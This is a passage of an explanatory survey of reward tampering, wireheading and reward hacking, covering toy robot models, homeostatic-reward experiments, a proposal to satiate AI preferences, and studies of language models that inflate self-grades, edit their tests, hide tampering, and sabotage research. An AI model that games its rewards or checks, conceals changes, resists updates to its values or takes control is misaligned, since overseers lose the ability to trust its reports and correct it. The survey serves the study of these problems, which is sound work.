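Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, which seems to count against Turner's view. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent tries everything repeatedly. If they applied to people, everybody would end up travelling across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. A real robot that tried every action would soon wreck itself, so nobody will build one that explores this way.

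The other argument is that training selects agents for high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that goes with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

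The two learners in the flat support the part of his case about exploration. A Q-learner that never explores cleans forever, and a policy gradient learner that starts with a 0.01% chance of tampering may also clean forever. They can't test the claim about motives, because a table with two estimates contains no thoughts.

Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods without a world model, and accepts that AIXI, which explicitly plans for reward, would probably pursue it. The blogger Gwern thinks these limits exclude too much. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), he holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

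### Three replies

**An agent can discover the difference between task and reward during ordinary work.** Turner's robot avoids reward-seeking because task and reward never diverged in its experience. Critics of the essay pointed out that this requires an almost perfect reward signal. If an owner rates the robot's work, the ratings will contain mistakes, and the robot can nearly always score slightly higher by considering what the owner will rate highly than by considering what is clean. It therefore encounters the difference without any special exploration. This objection is strong when errors are common and small, but weaker when the signal is accurate except at one lever that the robot never touches. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, added that earning slightly more reward doesn't guarantee that a policy will prevail in training, because other features of the training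 algorithm may favour the simpler policy.

**Learning a small exploit can make an agent learn a large one sooner.** The lever calculation treated pressing as unrelated to everything else the robot does, but in a neural network many decisions depend on the same parameters. Suppose the robot works in a kitchen where it can clean for a reward of 0.6 or nudge the camera away from a dirty corner for 0.7, and it starts by nudging on 10% of steps. Suppose also that half of any change in the log-odds of nudging carries over to the log-odds of pressing the lever in the hall. After about 266 units of time, the robot nudges on 90% of steps, and the probability of pressing has risen from 0.1% to 0.9%. That probability then takes another 301 units to reach one half. The total is 567 units, compared with 2,532 for a robot that meets only the lever. The carry-over of one half is invented, and the real figure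 has to come from experiments. If it were zero, learning to nudge the camera would not make the robot learn to press the lever any faster.

**Training may select for reasoning about reward.** An agent that meets many tasks could learn a separate trick for each, or learn once how to work out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) models this mathematically, dividing an AI's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how to get reward and those where it relies on task-specific know-how. Both kinds improve with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can take over if it starts out more effective and task-specific know-how doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also take over if both start out equally effective but it improves much faster.

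Training in more environments favors reward-seeking, provided it has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as specific skills. A lower starting probability then only means that training needs more environments before reward-seeking wins. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking begins to win is nearly a straight line.

The robot's equation suggests why variety matters. Suppose the robot has a habit of working out how to please the counter, but after 500 units of time it cleans so well that the habit brings no extra reward. If the habit starts at 0.1% and has an advantage of 0.4 until then, it reaches only about 0.125% before the advantage disappears. If the robot instead trains in 91 flats at once, with a tenth of each update carrying over to every other flat, the habit grows ten times as fast and passes 50% after about 253 units, while it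 still brings extra reward.

Nobody has fitted this model to a real training run, and its author says not to take the details too seriously. For example, it assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts. One commenter objected that reasoning about reward has drawbacks of its own, and that if it depends on specific skills, training could improve those skills instead. "Reward-seeking" here also covers more than tampering, including an AI that asks itself what the grader wants and then does careful work.

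### Values learned from experience

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers the kind of agent that Turner sets aside. It has a model of the world, learns a value function from past rewards, and carries out the plans that this function scores highest. Unlike the planners in the previous section, it can't run its reward program on an imagined future. It learns about the reward function only from the rewards it receives, so it generally pursues what it has learned to value, which need not include reward.

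He gives several reasons why the values might attach to the floor and not to the counter. One is that if the algorithm gives credit mainly to what the agent had in mind just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives slightly too late to get much credit. He calls another reason "finders keepers". The algorithm changes values only when a reward differs from the prediction, so once one concept predicts the reward, no error remains that would give value to a later concept.

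Suppose the robot predicts its reward by adding two weights, one for "dirt has gone" and one for "the counter is up", and adjusts both equally after an error. If it learns about dirt first, that weight reaches 0.6. Its predictions are then already correct when it discovers the counter, so the counter's weight stays at 0. If it notices both from the start, each weight ends at 0.3. Raising the counter without cleaning is therefore worth 0 to the robot in the first case and 0.3 in the second. It prefers cleaning, worth 0.6, in both cases, but in the second it would switch to the counter if cleaning became unpleasant enough.

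Byrnes would say the second robot has a *weak* wireheading drive, meaning that it wants more reward, other things being equal. A robot with a *strong* drive would want only reward. He expects the drive to usually be weak, since other concepts also get credit, and thinks nearly all people have a weak drive.

None of this protects the robot after it has tried the lever. Byrnes calls wireheading an attractor and compares it to an addictive drug. Before the first press, the robot evaluates the plan with its old value function, which may give it a low score. The press changes the value function, and the robot then uses the changed function to decide whether to press again. The effect of one press depends on the step size. The Q-learner needed nine presses at a step size of 0.1, but it would need only one at any step size above 0.6. A learner that stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly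 could also need only one press, because replaying the memory nine times has the same effect as nine presses.

An agent that understands its own learning has a reason to avoid the lever, much as a person may decide never to try a cigarette. Its incomplete exploration is then deliberate. This gives Turner's conclusion a firmer basis than luck, but only for an agent that already has other values and can foresee how pressing the lever would affect them. Turner therefore recommends keeping the lever out of the agent's reach until the agent can model the effects of pressing it.

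Byrnes himself notes a limit to this defence. An agent can avoid one lever, but it can't avoid grading errors that turn up throughout its work, and each error in its favour gives it a small taste of unearned reward. Disliking the lever doesn't make the agent safe either. Byrnes expects that, by default, it will sabotage updates to its values for the same reason that it avoids the lever.

### When learning never stops

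If training ends before the robot finds the lever, an accidental press in the owner's flat won't change its policy. Continual learning removes this protection. A Q-learner that presses by accident on 0.1% of steps reaches its ninth press after about 9,000 steps, or two and a half hours at one step per second. A policy that looked safe at the end of testing could therefore change later. The calculation assumes that every press brings a full reward, which isn't true of rewards that satiate.

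Continual learning can also correct a value estimate that is too high. Suppose the robot comes to assign high value to watching videos of its reward button being pressed, because they resemble real presses. No reward follows, so the algorithm lowers the estimate and the robot watches them less. The algorithm makes no such correction for a lever that actually delivers reward.

How an agent should act to keep its values depends on how training updates it. Commenters on Turner's essay considered an agent that likes raspberries but knows that its training rewards blueberries. If training keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward, the agent preserves its taste for raspberries by eating blueberries to score well. If training strengthens each habit that comes just before a reward, eating blueberries will give the agent a taste for them, so it should avoid them. Under the first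 kind of training, an agent might therefore use a lever it doesn't care about in order to survive training, and it would look just like a wirehead to an observer.

### What recent work on reward-seeking adds

In 2022 Turner assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the algorithm to strengthen. By 2025 he had withdrawn this assumption for language models, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

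It then matters how common such thoughts are at the start. The Geodesic post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* treats an AI's motives like actions, each with a probability. Two of the motives lead to identical behaviour in training, but only one also leads to good behaviour elsewhere. In the flat, these could be cleaning for the sake of the floor and cleaning for the sake of the counter. Both earn 0.6, so reward can't separate them, but whichever is more common at the start gets more reinforcement, and its lead grows. In the simulations, runs with different starting mixtures looked the same throughout training and behaved differently only in new situations.

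Barzdukas and colleagues found similar dynamics in language models that they had first trained on deliberate mixtures of behaviour. This shows that the mechanism can operate in a real network, but not how often it does so without such training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive which goals the agents carry into unfamiliar settings. A conspicuous counter might therefore be worse than a hidden one, even if the robot can reach neither.

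Some evidence also comes from a commercial model. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives models an instruction that conflicts with a hint that the grader rewards an odd number. A late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 followed the hint more often than an earlier checkpoint or the released model did. It did so for fields with names like "reward" or "score" but not for "cost" or "loss", which makes it unlikely that the model simply copied whatever number the prompt suggested.

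The model preferred a reward hint to an instruction, but it had no reward channel open to attack. Its motive is also uncertain, since it might value reward for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal. Its written reasoning was so long and convoluted that it would support almost any reading, and one of the researchers concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

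## Rewards that satiate, and tampering that has a price

In the flat, the thousandth press of the lever brings as much reward as the first. A meal, by contrast, is worth a lot to a hungry animal and little to a full one. If the robot's reward satiated in this way, a lever that satisfied it completely would soon bring no further reward, and the robot might go back to work. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests the common assumption that an agent gains nothing by gaming a reward that can yield only a fixed amount.

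The limit has to apply to the total reward, not just to each single reward. The lever never gave more than 1 per step, but pressing it forever still had a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Reward as relief

In a model of animal behaviour by Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, such a limit follows from the definition of reward. The body has variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, that each have an ideal value. The *drive* D measures how far the body's state H is from the ideal. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

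r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1}).

This is *homeostatic reward*. An outcome that increases the drive brings negative reward.

Suppose the robot has a single need h, which starts at 0.5, and its drive is h². Each step of cleaning lowers the need by 0.1. The rewards are then 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.25, the drive at the start. The sum has to come out this way, because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

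(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

This sum telescopes and the drive is never negative, so the total reward in an episode cannot exceed D₀. If the need grows back, the robot first loses exactly as much reward as it can regain by cleaning again.

With discounting, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T.

Every term after D₀ lowers the total, so the cap still holds. The agent gets closest to it by keeping its drive low at every step. Keramati and Gutkin likewise prove that, for animals, maximizing discounted reward also minimizes discounted deviations from the ideal state. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the drive at the start and the end, so an animal could starve all day and eat in the evening without losing any reward.

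The cap also requires that the need falls when the agent receives the reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate how much a food will reduce their need, because digestion is too slow to learn from. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so it brings reward without reducing the need. The terms of the sum then no longer cancel. Suppose a film of vanishing dirt makes the robot's program predict that the need will fall from 0.5 to 0.4, but the need stays at 0.5. Each showing brings a reward of 0.09, so showing the film forever brings a discounted total of 9 at γ = 0.99, while a lever that actually sets the need to zero can bring at most 0.25 in total.

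### A free reset in two small games

Metoyer gave a learning agent a lever of the second kind in two games from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earns a reward of up to 1 for succeeding, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes.

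The agent also receives homeostatic reward for three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts the episode at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so the cap is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Both games have an action called "done" that normally does nothing. In half of the comparison, it sets all three needs to zero without a penalty. The reward function stays the same, so the agent tampers with the function's input, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues.

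The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Some runs normalized the feedback, rescaling it within each small batch of experience to a common spread. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of two million steps.

| Game | Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Solved with the reset | Solved without the reset |
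| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding homeostatic reward at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. Agents therefore did worse with a satisfaction signal they could fill themselves than with no such signal. The results with normalization off can't show this, because agents with only the task reward solved no runs.

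### Why incentives don't explain the failure

An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so its total for the episode can't exceed 0.75. In half of the DoorKey layouts that Metoyer examined, the shortest solution takes 17 steps or fewer. An agent that presses once at the start and then takes a 17-step route gets 0.75 for the press and about 0.83 in discounted task reward. Its needs hardly grow on the way, so its total is nearly 1.6.

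Metoyer replayed solutions like this on 200 layouts of each game. The best of them earned a return of at least 1.46 on every layout, at every growth rate used in the reset experiments. The trained agents averaged about 0.7 on the same DoorKey layouts.

The best policy does tamper, but only once or twice, and then it completes the task. In a smaller version of DoorKey with two needs, those presses earned only 0.012 more than a route without any at the slower growth rate, and 0.048 more at the faster one. The agents failed because they didn't learn a policy that would have earned them more reward. A designer who looked only at incentives would have missed this and expected the reset to do almost no harm.

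Metoyer ran these checks after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole grid. The trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area, and the best policy under that restriction is unknown.

Some agents did badly on their own reward even without the reset. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, they dropped the key and picked it up again for much of the episode, which Metoyer calls farming. With normalization on, no run farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, so at the highest growth rate the runs that farmed earned a homeostatic reward below −1 per episode. When a fixed bonus for each event replaced homeostatic reward, all 20 runs farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups and a return of 77 per episode. The bonus had no cap, so incentives explain this farming, unlike the farming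 under homeostatic reward.

### What the agents learned instead

The evidence is too weak to say that these agents learned to tamper, because their policies stayed almost random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.95. The median entropy in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94. An agent that picks actions at random presses on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed on 6% or 10% of steps when the needs grew more slowly, and on 19% or 27% when they grew faster. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task and that its rate of pressing only adjusted to the growth of the needs.

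Metoyer predicted that at least 20% of the agents that found the goal and later failed would have started to learn the task and then lost that learning to the reset, but only 7 of 77 did. Most had reached the goal early by chance, typically within about 27,000 steps, and never went on to learn the task.

Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. A random agent presses about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which probably keeps its needs low enough to collect most of the cap before it has learned anything. The agent can then learn little from the frequent rewards except when to press. Success at the task is rare, and in a normalized batch the many small rewards for pressing may outweigh it. The runs without normalization can't settle this last point, because PPO didn't learn the task in those runs even when no reset was available.

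The reward formula suggests that lost guidance is also part of the explanation. At the start of an episode, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and earns a reward of about 0.25. Seven steps after a press, at the slower growth rate, that need is only 7/160, so the key earns about 0.002. Random pressing therefore removes most of the reward that would lead the agent toward the key and the door. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents with only the task reward never had this guidance and still solved 11 of 20 runs.

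Metoyer recorded 23 hypotheses before the experiments, and 9 failed. One was that farming becomes established before an agent has found the goal. Starting agents in the goal room early in training should then have prevented farming, but agents still farmed in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. Another was that agents would also farm in KeyCorridor, but they did so only temporarily. These failures are a reason to treat the remaining explanation with caution.

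The experiments come from a single author, Metoyer, and cover two small games and one algorithm, PPO. PPO includes a small bonus for keeping actions random. Metoyer never varied this bonus, which matters because the agents that failed acted almost completely at random.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the reward at every press, using DoorKey with normalization and the slower growth rate.

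| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

In the smaller version of the game, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. At 0.01, the best policy presses once and then reaches the goal, but most PPO agents kept pressing and never learned the task. At 0.1, Metoyer had expected 17 of 20 runs to keep tampering and only 3 to solve the task. All 20 solved it, though they learned more slowly than agents without a reset, and 7 still pressed at least once per episode on average.

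The runs don't show whether a penalty works once it passes the best policy's threshold, because none used a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, and another threshold lies in the same range. At γ = 0.99, pressing at random amounts to about 14 presses after discounting, so the total penalty exceeds the entire cap of 0.75 once the penalty per press is above about 0.05. This second threshold may matter more for a learner that starts out random.

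The penalty also worked under ideal conditions, because the agent incurred it for every press. A designer who relies on a detector can't penalize tampering that the detector misses, as happened in REALab.

### A drug-like fruit in Snake

In DoorKey, the penalty for pressing is immediate. If the penalty comes later, discounting can make it too small to matter. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) gives an example based on the game Snake, in which a player steers a growing snake around a grid and loses by hitting a wall or the snake's own body. An ordinary seed brings a reward of r and makes the snake 1 unit longer. A "drug" fruit brings k times as much reward but makes the snake u units longer, and a longer snake is harder to steer.

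Behzadan and colleagues call the agent addicted if it values the drug more highly than the alternative even though the drug leaves it in a worse position. Let V be the value of the agent's position after a seed, and V/l its value after a drug, with l greater than 1. The agent prefers the drug if

kr + γV/l > r + γV.

On an 8 × 8 grid, a snake that starts 4 units long has room to eat at most 60 seeds, so V can't exceed 60r. The drug is therefore certain to win if (k − 1)/γ exceeds 60. A further condition, u > k, means that the drug brings less reward per unit of length than seeds do.

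The main experiment used k = 6, u = 8 and γ = 0.9. Behzadan and colleagues say that these values meet both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is only about 5.6, and meeting the first condition would require k to be above 55. The second would then require a drug that adds more than 55 units, nearly enough to fill all 64 squares at once. An agent may still prefer the drug at k = 6, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the experiment doesn't test the formula.

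Its results are also weak evidence of addiction. Q-learning agents in the drug versions scored lower than agents for which the fruit did nothing. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. The lower scores could come from the snake's extra length alone, because the fruit lengthened the snake in the drug versions but not in the comparison runs.

The inequality describes an agent that correctly maximizes its discounted reward. Its choice is a mistake only if we score the whole game without discounting. At γ = 0.9, a loss 20 steps away counts for 12% of its full value, so the agent may accept a crash that it accurately predicts. The DoorKey agents, by contrast, did badly even on discounted reward.

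### The noisy television

Some rewards have no cap. When task rewards are rare, designers may add a reward for curiosity to make the agent explore. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for errors in predicting what they would see next. As the agent learns to predict most places, the reward there fades and the agent moves on, but a television that shows random pictures stays unpredictable, so the reward for watching it doesn't fade.

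Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. TNW (2018) reported a significant dip in performance. According to Metoyer, the television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still found the reward in the maze.

Like the reset, the channel button gives reward without helping with the task. But if every change of channel gave a reward of 0.5, watching forever would yield a discounted return of 50 at γ = 0.99, so a curious agent can have an incentive to stay. This is reward hacking rather than tampering, because the pictures are surprising and the reward program measures that correctly.

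Researchers have tried several ways to remove the reward for noise. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict how uncertain each next observation would be, and subtracted this uncertainty from the curiosity reward. In MiniGrid mazes with a television that responded to the agent's actions, this agent explored widely, while an agent with ordinary curiosity got stuck. The method in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) treats a view as new only if it is more than one step away from a familiar one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding improvements in the agent's predictions, which random pictures can't produce, but calls the general problem open.

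The harm the television does depends on the reward and the set-up. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that rewarding raw prediction error fails completely when there is noise. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the agent couldn't influence the noise. There, a PPO agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the television room as an agent trained by another method, but its success rate fell by only about 11%.

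### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed satiation as a safety measure in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. Training may give an AI wants that its developers never intended, and some of these could be easy to grant, such as wanting a high score from a grader. Redwood argues that developers should consider granting such wants as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. It compares these wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, although most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

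To set the reward, developers would offer the AI a choice on a typical task between a guaranteed reward, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among things that are easy to provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent, then give that amount throughout deployment. If all the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, trying to take control is attractive only if the chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the AI's confidence that the developers will keep giving the reward. An AI that is 90% confident would need a chance above about 89%.

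Suppose the robot's goal is a high counter, and its owner ends all reward after catching it pressing the lever. With γ = 0.99, cleaning for 0.6 per step is worth 60, so pressing is better if the risk of discovery is below about 0.67% per step. If the owner instead gives the robot 0.99 per step until he catches it tampering, not tampering is worth 99, and pressing is better only if the risk is below about 0.01%. But the robot then gets 0.99 whether or not it cleans.

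Redwood Research accepts that a satisfied AI may try less hard. More training might restore the effort, but it could also cause "hedonic adaptation", after which rewards that are easy to provide no longer satisfy the AI. If the AI also has ambitious goals, meeting its easily satisfied preferences may leave those goals driving its behavior. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. When the post's author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model largely denied having such easily satisfied preferences. Redwood Research doesn't claim the proposal would work for AIs far more powerful than humanity.

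The DoorKey result shows that removing the incentive to abandon a task doesn't guarantee that a learner will do it. But those agents had the reset from the first step of training and never learned the skill. The proposal mainly concerns an AI that is already capable, and the payments it describes needn't change the deployed model. The result is therefore more relevant to the extra training that developers might use to restore lost effort.

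Another difference is that the DoorKey agent gets satisfaction by tampering, while the AI in the proposal gets it from the developers and loses it if they catch it tampering. The runs that penalize tampering are a closer match, and they are mildly encouraging, since a penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore performance on the task. They can't show whether an AI would believe a promise of satisfaction or reveal its other goals, because a PPO agent in a grid world is never promised anything and has no other goals to reveal.

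## Language models that can write their own score

A language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward can change its reward at every step, like the robot with its lever. Africa and Ting built a small version of this situation. Each action consists of an answer and a grade from 0 to 1, and the model can give a grade of 1 however bad the answer is. By Lemma 1, the best policy always gives a grade of 1.

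### Three ways to use a grade

The experiment trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. The outside score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases the summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds. After every round, a policy-gradient method compared the reward with a running average and adjusted the probability of everything the model had written, including the grade.

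| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the Selfgrade condition, reward quickly rose to about 0.95, while accuracy on summaries stayed near 0.05. Llama's accuracy on the same task reached about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the mean grade minus the mean accuracy. With self-grades as reward, grade inflation was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

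A model may overrate its work even when nothing depends on the grade. The Honest condition measures this, because it uses the same prompts as Selfgrade and differs only in what sets the reward. Inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews, but about 0.55 on summaries. Control over the reward therefore accounts for the remaining 0.37 on summaries, about 40% of the total.

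Part of that 0.37 comes from worse summaries, since inflation also rises when accuracy falls. If the models in the Honest condition summarized as well as Llama did in Control, their mean grade was about 0.75, compared with about 0.97 in Selfgrade. Higher grades would then account for 0.22 of the difference and lower accuracy for 0.15. The 0.55 is also an uncertain measure of overconfidence, because a good summary that uses different words from the reference gets a low ROUGE score. A model that fairly gave such a summary 0.7 would count as inflating its grade.

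Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because the model expects little reward from honest work there, which makes a guaranteed 1 more attractive. But inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so it can only be small on tasks the model does well. If accuracy on film reviews was 80%, for example, inflation there could be at most 0.20. The difference between the tasks may therefore have little to do with ambiguity.

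Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the task. The robot must either clean or press at each step, but a model can solve a sum and then give itself full marks. Africa and Ting propose that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. This doesn't quite fit the set-up, because a correct answer brings no extra reward once every answer gets a 1. Mistral may have kept a skill it already had, because when all grades are 1, the reward equals its running average and the algorithm has almost nothing left to reinforce or discourage.

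A model can also influence its grade without writing the number, if it praises its own answer and the grader believes it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a second language model graded answers to science questions against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In one training run, the model eventually cited the rubric or vouched for its answer's correctness, length or structure in 75.2% of answers. When the researchers told the same grader to give no credit for such claims alone, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model with different preliminary training made such claims in 1.7% of answers, and its score barely changed. By Africa and Ting's test, the claims are tamper actions, because they change the grader's score even if the scientific content stays the same.

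### Editing a score that trains nothing

In the Selfgrade condition, an inflated self-grade changes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and makes the model more likely to inflate its next grade. A model that alters its score during a test gets a better mark, but its weights stay the same, so the test can reveal a tendency to tamper without strengthening it.

The best-known early study of reward tampering in language models, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Carson Denison and colleagues, Anthropic, 2024), belongs to the second kind. The researchers trained a model in a sequence of environments that each rewarded some form of cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. The final environment gave it access to a version of its own code,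 including the part that computed its reward. The researchers never trained the model in this last environment, and Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee point out in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that the files it could edit played no part in its actual training.

The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and tried to hide the change in 7 of those 45. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

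Training the model to stop flattering users substantially reduced the tampering, but it still tampered more often than the helpful-only model. Adding training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness made no significant difference. The conditions favoured tampering, since the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and given it a private space for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic situations.

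The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a later experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the researchers' finding that the model started to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors at the point in training when it learned to hack its rewards. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the other bad behavior didn't appear.

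In a related result on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, but with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. The effect of a tampered reward on other behavior therefore depends partly on the instructions the model was given when it earned the reward.

### When the edited test does train the model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models control over a reward that changes their weights. The model has to use arithmetic to combine a few numbers into a target number. It writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test that determines its reward. It can edit both files. The researchers also check every solution against the original problem, but they don't use the result as reward.

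Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. Because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, about 1.2% of these solutions were cheats. After imitating them, the models almost never cheated, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating on 96% of problems. A model that edits its score can therefore influence another model's training, even if the edit doesn't affect its own weights.

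Imitation raised the chance of an action that had been too rare to learn. In the robot's policy-gradient equation, raising the starting probability of a press from 0.01% to 1% makes the wait about 90 times shorter. Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Models began cheating later at 5% than at 10% or 20%. The examples also influenced how models cheated. The model that reached 96% had been trained to imitate o4-mini, and it disabled the test. A model that discovered cheating by itself left the test alone and changed the problem to one it could solve.

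Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after imitating the cheats, although the same model inflated its grades in Africa and Ting's experiment. This may be because inflating a grade is closer to normal behavior than editing a test. A model that grades itself has to write some number and will often write a high one by chance, but it may never try the extra step of editing a test.

The reward available for honest work also matters. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests for programming problems during training. Both models went through the same stages in five runs each. In the first 10 steps or so, they often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new tests too. Then, without intervention, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that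 any solution passed.

When the problems were easier, the larger model kept solving them honestly, but the smaller one, which solved fewer, still returned to tampering. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to tampering. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the incentive to tamper is the gap between the honest reward and the maximum. Wu and Tang acknowledge that developers could simply deny the model write access to its tests, and that they granted it to study the behavior.

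Training on demonstrations of good work can reduce reward tampering. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the Countdown-Code task to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that also learns from human demonstrations. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped doing the arithmetic and changed the test instead. The model that also learned from demonstrations rarely cheated, and it was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true reward.

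### The safety gridworlds in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games, into text. Each game reports an observed reward and keeps a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. The prompts showed the grid and listed the available actions but didn't explain the goal. Four models played without any training on the games.

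One game has the bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward can reach about 55 and the hidden score about 15.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gaps suggest that three of the models used the bucket, which counts as tampering with the input to the reward function. But a model that moved onto the bucket's square by accident would also produce a gap, and all of the observed rewards were far below what a model could get by tampering deliberately.

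The other exploits did not involve tampering with the reward channel. In a boat race that rewards agents for crossing arrows in the right direction, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. In another game, all four models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very good hidden score in a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, but only because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect.

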